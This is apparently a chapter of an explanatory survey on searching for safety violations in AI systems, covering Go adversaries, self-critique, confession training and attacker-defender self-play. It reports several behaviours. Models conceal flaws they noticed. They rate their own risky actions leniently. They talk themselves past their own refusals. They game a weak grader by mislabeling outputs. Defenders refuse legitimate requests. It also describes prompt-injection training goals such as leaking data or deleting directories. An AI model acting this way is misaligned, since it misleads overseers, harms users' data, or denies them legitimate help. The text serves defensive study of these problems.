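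In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had received much more training. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and *Beyond the Board* reports 27% at 65,536. Another adversary found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even at 65,536 positions per move.

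Their second defence, an arms race, made attacks harder without removing the weakness. For nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, using 26% as much total compute as the defender. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

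For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans half the board. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play itself was a likely cause of the weakness.

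Throughout these experiments, defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. A developer who stops looking for new attacks can therefore easily end up with a program that passes every old test and still has the weakness. Wu adds that each adversary tends to find one or two flaws and exploit them, leaving many others undiscovered. A search could instead aim for variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does this with MADRID, which looks directly for a range of situations in which game-playing agents fail, without training an adversary.

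More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary's success rate was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. This doesn't show that the problem is gone, because they didn't train a new adversary against their network, and new adversaries had defeated the earlier defences.

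KataGo has kept improving. By 2026 its public training run had produced about 95 million self-play games, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project has since released a strong transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results against a cyclic adversary. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of rings and surrounding groups to cover with examples.

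### When planning against a constraint works

KataGo had an accurate world model. Suppose the robot on the ledge doesn't, and its model gives a slip zero probability. Every trajectory that ends in a fall contains a slip, so the model gives P(τ) = 0 for all of them. The planner then finds no violation, however long it runs, even though the real robot falls in 9.6% of its walks.

With a smaller error, such as putting the chance of a slip at 0.01% per step, the planner could still find the fall, but it would estimate the overall risk at about 0.1%, nearly a hundred times too low. It therefore helps to give every disturbance anyone can think of at least a small probability, and to treat the resulting ranking with caution. Real trials also help, because if the robot walked the ledge 50 times on a safety rope, the chance of seeing no slip would be under 1%.

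The danger is greater when the search uses the robot's own model. If that model includes no chance of slipping, the robot will take the ledge over a longer, safer path. Planners tend to favour routes where their model is too optimistic, so the agent may spend much of its time in situations the model gets wrong. Reversing the goal doesn't correct the model, so the search will miss the same hazards. An outside simulator, like the one in the aircraft tests, may at least have different errors.

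For a coding agent, the developer can often avoid the problem by running commands on a throwaway machine. The file system is then real, including its junctions, and the developer needs to simulate only the users and outside services.

The model must also be able to represent the constraint, or the planner can't recognise a violation. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine whether a move is legal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate chess moves, under the constraint that every move must be legal. One of its attackers considers each legal move it could play and picks the one most likely to be followed by an illegal reply from the model. But a world model that records file paths and not where junctions lead can't represent the loss of a photograph through a junction. "Never mislead the user" is even harder to represent,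 because it depends on what the user comes to believe.

Finally, the search must not depend on the value estimates it is supposed to test, which was the problem with KataGo's search. The same problem could arise with tree search inside language models. *STAIR* (2025) trains a model to reason step by step about whether a request is harmful. It improves the model over repeated rounds using a "safety-informed" tree search over these steps, and also applies the approach when the model answers users. The search looks for safe and helpful answers, but a developer could reverse it to look for reasoning that ends in a harmful answer. If the model's own safety scores guided the reversed search, it would tend to abandon any harmful line of reasoning that the model mistook for a safe one. The search could find those cases if a separate checker scored the finished answers.

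## Self-critique: asking a model to find the faults in its own work

A language model that writes text or code usually has no separate planner to reverse, so a developer can instead ask the model to reread its own work and point out the faults. This takes one extra request and works on anything the model can write, so it is often the first search a developer tries. How many faults the model finds depends a good deal on how the developer asks.

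### Generate, critique, revise

Self-critique usually runs as a loop. Suppose the coding agent writes a script to clear out old build files. It then rereads the script, lists any ways the script could delete a file outside the project folder, and rewrites it to fix them. The loop can repeat until the critique finds no more faults, though this null result doesn't prove that none remain.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on this loop and shows what each step needs. The first draft has to be the model's best effort, because some studies had reported gains that only made up for a poor first prompt. The revision has to fix the stated fault without adding another, which models can generally do if the criticism is reliable. The critique is the bottleneck, because the model has to notice the fault and describe it correctly,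 and a false criticism can spoil a good draft.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped their models revise summaries. Large models improved their summaries by following their own critiques, at least when they wrote several and used the most promising one. Small models gained almost nothing. However, writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well, so critiques may not have been the best use of the computing time.

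A developer looking for violations should keep every critique, even if the agent then fixes the fault. Otherwise, the agent repairs one script and leaves no record that it tends to write scripts with that fault.

### Noticing a fault and stating it

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: producing an answer, telling that an answer is flawed, and stating the flaw so that a person can see it. To measure them on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and looked at how good a single answer was on average. They then let the model's own judgement of whether an answer was flawed pick the better of the two, and measured how good the chosen answers were. Finally, they had the model state a fault in each answer. People judged whether the fault was real and how serious it was, and the answer with the less serious fault won. (For puzzles with known solutions, a program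 did the judging.)

If a model gets half its answers right and makes two independent attempts at each question, both are wrong a quarter of the time, so choosing perfectly between them would raise its score from 50% to 75%. The closer a method of choosing gets to 75%, the better the model can recognize its own mistakes.

On summaries, choosing answers by the model's judgement gave better results than choosing them by its stated critiques, so the models seemed to recognise flaws that they did not articulate. The same was true of 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every part of a logical formula holds. Critiques gave better results for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On RACE, the models could correct wrong answers almost perfectly but were worse at identifying which answers needed correcting. The method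 slightly favours critiques because someone checks each one, so the model can benefit from a lucky guess.

"Recognise" may be too strong a word for what the model did with the summaries. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might identify a careless author by writing style and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong in it. Such a low mark is still useful to a developer, who can investigate the suspicious cases by other means.

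Those were models from 2022. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the errors a model detects with the errors it reports. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning and let it continue. On school maths problems, models from DeepSeek's R1 family carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The effect persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again from scratch. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 43% of the errors in its reasoning.

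Silent recovery was much rarer when the mistake was the model's own. The smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the original problems and still gave the correct final answer on 1.9% of them, or about one in nine of those failures. No other model had a higher recovery rate. Experiments with planted errors can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a model detects its own errors.

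Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, measured how often models notice a flaw but don't report it. They gave models 3,146 questions that could not be answered properly, for instance because the text contradicted the picture. Five reasoning models mentioned the question's flaw in 47% of their reasoning traces but only 28% of their final answers. When the models mentioned a flaw in their reasoning, they left it out of the answer 46% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 28% of the time, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision 68%. These flaws were in the user's question, and the rate may differ for flaws in a model's own work. Even so, a developer who reads only the final critique may miss findings that appear in the reasoning.

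*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find errors in written reasoning, and all six had the most trouble with omissions. When prompted to look specifically for omissions, they caught more but also raised more false alarms. In a clean-up script, for example, every line may be correct, but the script may lack the check for junctions that would have protected the user's photographs.

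### Self-correction without outside help

The case for self-critique rests on the idea that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this by having models answer each question several times and then choose the best of their own answers. If recognition were easier, the chosen answers should have been better than random picks. In 54 of 56 experiments, with models up to GPT-4 Turbo, they were not significantly better. When one small model, LLaMA-2 7B, chose among its answers, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 37% to 20%. The test is demanding, since choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong, and some real gains may have been too small to detect.

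Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature, finding no study in which a model reliably corrected itself using only its own prompted feedback, except on tasks that were unusually easy to check. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. Some of the more impressive results came from experiments that used the correct answers during correction, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

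Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they can't see the error or because something stops them from acting on it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

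A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could correct most of the errors when they came from a user, but usually failed to correct them in their own replies.

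Tsui traces this to training data. People who write or select example answers prefer polished ones, so a typical example contains no "wait" or "however" followed by a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut that model's blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training is full of such corrections, had either a small blind spot or a negative one, where they corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

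Reasoning training has therefore changed the results since the early studies, but it hasn't settled whether a model can be relied on to find the faults in its own work. Tsui's measure counts right answers, including any that a model reaches by silently correcting itself as the R1 models did, so a good score doesn't mean that the model will report the fault. Tsui also measured the blind spot using planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. That is a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to catch. It also suggests that a fresh review by the same model won't be enough to catch many natural errors.

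*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found that most of the stronger reasoning models judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models' reasoning. Only two judged their own more accurately.

Training a model as a critic helps too. Saunders and colleagues trained a critic that wrote more useful critiques than a general-purpose model did, but less useful ones than people did. According to Kamoi and colleagues, such training works when there is plenty of data, and many of the methods they reviewed used more than 100,000 examples. Tsui's result suggests that far fewer may be enough to get a model to use knowledge it already has.

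### Feedback from outside the model

Reliable feedback from outside the model helps self-correction most. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works when the model can run its code, submit a proof to a proof checker or look up a fact.

For the deletion rule, the developer can run the script on a throwaway machine and give the agent a list of the files that disappeared. The list shows that the photographs are gone, so the agent doesn't have to work out that a junction leads outside the project. A run can also confirm a criticism such as "This could delete files outside the folder", which remains unproven until someone builds the folder the critique describes and runs the script in it.

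Outside feedback covers only what somebody tested, so if no test folder contains a junction, the agent has no reason to revise the script. In Guillemot's case, no test covered the clean-up step that deleted the home directory. An agent that keeps revising until the tests pass may also produce a script that works on little besides those tests, so the developer should withhold some of them from the agent.

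When no program can check a rule, such as a ban on leaking confidential information, developers often ask a model to judge whether the rule was broken. The easiest model to ask is the one that has just done the work.

### The same action in a fresh context

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had about ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate their own actions, and varied where in the conversation the action appeared. In the fresh-context version, the user's first message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in its next turn.

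One set of tests used bug fixes for real software projects. The model wrote a fix, called a patch, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's own tests to see which patches worked. To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, they used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one working patch and one failing patch at random, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be their ratings. Then

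AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

This is the probability that the working patch gets the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the working patch always gets the higher rating, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The ratings therefore ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1, 8 and 11 times in 100, respectively. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose much more for failing patches, the ones a check is meant to catch, than for working ones.

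In a security test, the researchers hid comments in the project files with instructions to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, models approved these patches five times as often when judging them as their own earlier work. Ratings changed most in simulated office tasks. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Some ratings moved in the opposite direction, but five to ten times less often.

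The bias appeared when the patch sat in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch was not enough to produce the bias. In a fresh context, attributing the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody typically changed ratings by less than half a point out of 10. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think longer before rating code for risk did not remove the bias. The bias is separate from models' preference for text from their own family, because the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

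A developer can easily miss this problem when testing a self-check. In the bug-fixing tests, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the model rated another model's patches, even if the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests the check on saved examples would therefore measure 0.99, set the threshold for blocking a patch accordingly, and get 0.89 in use. However, some bias also appeared in tests of risky computer use where the model had not produced the action. Tsui also found a large effect with errors that the model hadn't made. One difference is that Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating.

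The remedy is to copy the action and its history into a new conversation and ask for the judgement there. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the same separation for reviewing a model's written work. Using a new conversation takes more compute because the model has to process the whole history again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unknown how large the bias is in an agent that has worked for hours. They also point out that the bias can occur without deliberate concealment, so a developer who has ruled out scheming still has to guard against it.

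### Reasoning past a constraint

A model can also make the right judgement and then ignore it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied models given extra training in mathematics, science or programming, none of which encouraged harmful behaviour. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a standard set of 313 harmful requests before this training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

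In 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the model used its written reasoning to justify breaking its own rule, even though nobody was trying to trick it. It assumed, without evidence, that the user had a legitimate purpose or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. A coding agent might likewise note that a folder is outside the project, assume the user would want it emptied anyway, and empty it.

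In this kind of failure, the model critiques its work correctly but still makes the wrong decision. Yong and Bach's explanation, based on the models' internal activity, is that the extra training made the models more inclined to comply in general, and the excuses then weakened the internal signal that marked a request as harmful. When the researchers artificially restored that signal partway through the reasoning, the models began refusing again.

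When Yong and Bach instead asked the models to classify each request as safe or unsafe, three of them answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. This suggests asking for the verdict separately, before the model starts on the request, and letting a program act on it. All the requests in the test were harmful, though, so these figures measure recall but don't measure false alarms.

The researchers addressed the problem by adding a few examples of careful reasoning about safety to the extra training. As few as 50 examples raised one model's refusal rate above 95% while preserving its reasoning ability. The study covered open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the problem may be less common in models that already get such training. It could return whenever someone retrains a model for a new purpose without those examples.

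### Training a model to confess

A fresh reviewer sees only the transcript. The model that did the work may have information about a shortcut that the transcript doesn't show, but ordinary training gives it little reason to report the shortcut. If a grader overlooks the shortcut, the model gets a higher reward by not reporting it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change that incentive. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions and constraints that applied, states whether its answer met each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. For the coding agent, the list should include the rule against deleting files outside the project.

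Training uses two rewards. The reward for the answer affects only how the model learns to answer. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score affects only how the model learns to confess. Admitting a violation therefore never lowers the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it gained by cheating and gets another for confessing honestly.

The grader of confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. For example, a programming task might be so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model then earns more reward on average by cheating. If denying the trick would also fool the confession grader half the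 time, an honest confession earns more reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can show exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to label its sentences with the required word counts, whatever their real length, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

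OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that, on average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The recall, or share of violations it confessed to, therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about 91% if the model broke the rules in half its answers, but only 56% if it did so in a tenth of them.

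Barak and colleagues compared a later version before and after training. After training, it was generally more likely to state plainly that it had broken a rule. It seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

The model confesses in the same conversation in which it acted, the arrangement that made models lenient in the study by Khullar and colleagues. Barak and colleagues think this could also help, because the model can draw on its internal activity from the original task, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's. Until someone does, it would be sensible to also ask for a separate judgement in a fresh context.

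Almost all of the violations that the model failed to confess were ones it had not recognised, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realise it had made a mistake. A coding agent that doesn't understand junctions will report in good faith that it deleted nothing outside the project, and rewarding honesty won't change that report. The confession's fixed form is another limit, since a model may answer truthfully about every constraint on its list and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues consider the model's written reasoning a better place to look for such problems.

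## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Confession training rewards a model for reporting faults it has detected, but it does little to address those it has missed. A developer can train a second player, the *attacker*, to search for ways to provoke the missed faults in the target, called the *defender*. The attacker earns a reward whenever the defender breaks a rule, and the defender earns one for keeping it. Training them together is a kind of *self-play*, in which one or more related models play opposing roles and improve against each other.

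### How the game works

For the deletion rule, the attacker might write an awkward request or plant a misleading file in the project folder. The coding agent then does its task on a throwaway machine, and a program compares the lists of files from before and after. If a photograph outside the folder is gone, the attacker gains a point and the agent loses one. After a batch of rounds, training makes each model more likely to repeat whatever earned it points. As the agent learns to resist the old attacks, they stop earning points, so the attacker has to find new attacks.

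Most published versions deal with harmful requests instead of deleted files, so the checker is usually a judge model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a plain request to disguise it. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the reasoning it wrote as attacker. A judge model called WildGuard then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

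Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores if the defender refuses one of them. Otherwise, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) rewards its defender for helping with harmless requests for the same reason.

The defender's score in Self-RedTeam has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

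| Judge's view of the request | Defender refuses | Defender answers safely | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same totals with the sign reversed. The bottom right-hand cell shows a weakness. If a disguise makes the judge mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, the defender is penalized no more for a harmful answer than for a refusal. A developer could fix this by giving harm more weight. Self-RedTeam also gives the attacker a bonus when the judge classifies the rewritten request the same way as the original. This keeps the attacker on task, but it also discourages disguises that fool the judge, and those are probably the ones a developer would most like to see.

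Models with safety training often refuse to act as attackers. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary Llama model frequently declined to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on worked examples of rewriting. *Learning to Attack and Defend* overcomes refusals by first training the attacker alone against a fixed defender, then training both together.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

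Let y_A be the attacker's prompt, y_D the defender's answer, and r(y_A, y_D) the judge's score for the answer, between −1 and 1. The attacker follows a strategy π_A and the defender a strategy π_D. The game is then

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

where E is the average over the prompts and answers that the two strategies produce. The defender tries to raise this average and the attacker tries to lower it. The game is *zero-sum*, because one side gains exactly what the other loses.

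A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when both choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because neither can then do better by playing differently.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that a harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and the defender can always score 0 by refusing.

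The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt draws a harmful answer from the defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average to −1. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the defender's average is −1. But the defender could raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so the players were not at equilibrium.

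If training reached this point, a developer would have a guarantee much stronger than a null result. But "safe" here means only that the judge's score is not negative, so every mistake the judge makes weakens the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models answer partly at random. The argument then limits only the average score for each prompt. Suppose that when someone asks the coding agent to free up disk space, it does so safely 60% of the time, for a score of +1, and wipes the user's photographs 40% of the time, for −1. Its average is +0.2. If the attacker has another request on which the agent can score no better than 0, it will always send that one. The agent then has no reason to change how it handles the disk-space request, because it never comes up, and the attacker has no reason to switch to it, because the attacker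 would score lower. The players are at a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent still wipes photographs in 40% of the runs where a real user asks for disk space.

Wen and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only on average, and they propose a stricter condition, called a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must give the best available answer to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. Since the defender can always refuse for a score of at least 0, the best available answer never scores below 0, and a defender that meets the condition has no chance of giving a harmful one. But this stronger guarantee rests mostly on assuming that the defender meets the condition. Training can improve the defender only on prompts it receives, so nothing pushes it towards the best answer on the rest. Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally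 intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training the two sides in turn.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. In their theorem, the attacker can switch to any prompt. A trained attacker can use only the prompts it has learned to write, so two models may stop improving against each other simply because the attacker no longer finds new attacks. KataGo, for example, played millions of games against itself without learning to defend its rings.

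### Results from Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five open models with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one test, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 74% of a set of disguised harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak. Training it only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. They also trained a model with a different judge, and WildGuard still rated it safer than the original, so the gains don't seem to come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes.

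During training, the defender's success rate at avoiding harmful answers settled near 100%, but the five trained models still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of the WildJailbreak requests. A developer who looked only at the game would have seen little sign of these failures.

The models also remained weak against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The game did not include such attacks, since each Self-RedTeam round consists of one request and one answer. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn method, only from 76% to 66%. It halved the success rate of PAIR, which refines a single request over repeated attempts, from 22% to 11%.

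### Keeping the attacks varied

Training the attacker alone made its attacks much less varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. When the defender stayed fixed, 86% of the attacks used the same tactic, even though the attacker started from many different requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Against a fixed defender, an attacker that finds one working trick can keep using it, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer did with "invisible". A defender that learns will stop responding to the trick, and the attacker then gains more by finding another.

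A defender that learns may not be enough to keep the attacker's attempts varied, though. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, updating the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times. The study measured how much the attacker's attempts at the same goal differed in meaning. This variety rose at first in two of the three runs, but by the end of all three it had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's level.

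Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who tracked only this rate would have seen the attacker steadily improve, without noticing that it was trying a narrower range of attacks. Tava measured how similar the attacks were rather than how many separate weaknesses they exposed, so the effect on recall is uncertain. But it would be sensible to track variety alongside success, and to keep earlier versions of the attacker, which may still find weaknesses using attacks that the final version no longer tries.

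### A defender that always refuses

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, point out that a defender can satisfy Liu and colleagues' theorem and still be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no answer scores better than a refusal, and the defender refuses everything. The defender scores 0 and can't do better on those requests, and the attacker can't lower the score of a defender that always refuses, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium. An ideal defender, which would help with every legitimate request and refuse the rest, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the two defenders can't be distinguished by their scores.

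This objection is stronger against the theorem than against Self-RedTeam as Liu and colleagues built it. They included harmless requests to prevent this outcome, and their trained Qwen models answered slightly more of the harmless requests in one standard test than the original models did.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, Safety Self-Play, in which the risk is greater. It also trains one model as both attacker and defender, but it uses only harmful goals, and its judge gives refusals the top score for defence, so the model could get a perfect defence score by refusing everything. The trained models refused about a quarter of the safe requests in a test of excessive caution. The other defences in the comparison refused between 28% and 36%, so Safety Self-Play did relatively well, but few people would use a coding agent that refused a quarter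 of their legitimate requests.

Safety Self-Play's main addition is a memory of past failures. It stores attacks that beat the defender, along with goals for which the attacker failed to write a working attack, and replays them in later rounds. This guards against the defender forgetting how to resist old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Cases with the worst results and those replayed least get priority, and a case is dropped once the model handles it well enough. Both sides' scores tended to rise with the memory, whereas without it they swung around the midpoint and neither side made lasting progress.

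### One model on both sides

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns the use of a single set of weights for both roles. When the defender wins a round, training makes its answer more likely and the attack less likely. When it loses, training does the reverse. If both roles share weights, an adjustment to one also changes the other. Let J_A and J_D be the attacker's and defender's expected scores, and let ∇ denote the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a score fastest. After a defender training step of size η, the attacker's expected score changes by approximately

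η ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely the two directions align. If the directions are opposed, every improvement in defence also weakens the attacker. The researchers argue that the model then drifts towards what they call *self-consistency*. It stops writing attacks that it can resist, and training puts too little pressure on it to find stronger ones.

The formula shows that this interference can happen, but it takes an experiment to measure how large it is. It may be small, because the model receives different instructions in each role and a large network may be able to keep the roles separate.

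An alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable weights, called *LoRA adapters*. One adapter is active when the model attacks and the other when it defends, so training one leaves the other unchanged. Each adapter increases the number of parameters by about 1% to 3%, so this method needs far fewer computing resources than training two full models.

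The separate adapters produced stronger attackers. La Malfa and colleagues had attackers from both methods write attacks for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the original, untrained model. At 3 billion parameters, the adapter-based attacker succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 18%. At 7 billion, the figures were 24% and 9%. When the researchers set the methods against each other, adapter-based attackers beat Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% to 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers beat the adapter-based defenders 6% of the time.

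The defence results depend on model size. On one set of disguised harmful requests, harmful answers from the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 28% to 23% with Self-RedTeam and to 12% with separate adapters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they fell from 15% to 12% with Self-RedTeam and to 13% with adapters. At that size, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. Larger networks may keep the roles apart better, or small adapters may be too limited to make full use of a large model. Some adapter training also broke down completely, leaving a model that produced strings of exclamation marks.

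Wang and colleagues, however, found that splitting Safety Self-Play into two independent models made the defender worse. PAIR's success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 2.4% with a shared model and 6.9% with separate ones. But that comparison measured only the defender. A developer who wants to use the attacker to search for violations should care more about how strong its attacks are, and the available evidence on that, from one study of small models, favours separation.

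Giving the attacker and defender separate adapters doesn't stop the defender from refusing everything, because the scoring is unchanged. Both adapters also start from the same frozen model, so the attacker and defender still share whatever that model failed to learn.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker worked mainly on *prompt injection*, placing instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. Its training goals included getting an agent to leak private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. Deleting the directory would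 break a version of the deletion rule.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a single search result. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. If the submission breaks the rules of the exercise, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Training then updates both.

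Withholding the reward for invalid attacks matters because an attacker can easily win by cheating. It might edit parts of the task that no outsider could reach, or supply harmful material itself and ask the defender only to translate it. A developer would learn nothing useful from either. OpenAI used both programs and language models to reject such attempts. Some questionable attacks still earned rewards in its experiments on conflicting instructions. Attackers there often exploited ambiguous rules by making an innocent request that the automatic grader counted as a violation.

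In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as it did in Tava's study. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses. To test whether an attacker learned to do this, the researchers trained one against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it had written for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each model.

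A separate experiment also gave evidence of lasting progress. Later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, including old ones. An attacker that had only adapted to its latest opponent would have lost some of its earlier skills.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.6

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks and asked models to write new ones. The defender was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without testing it first, and better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human testers.

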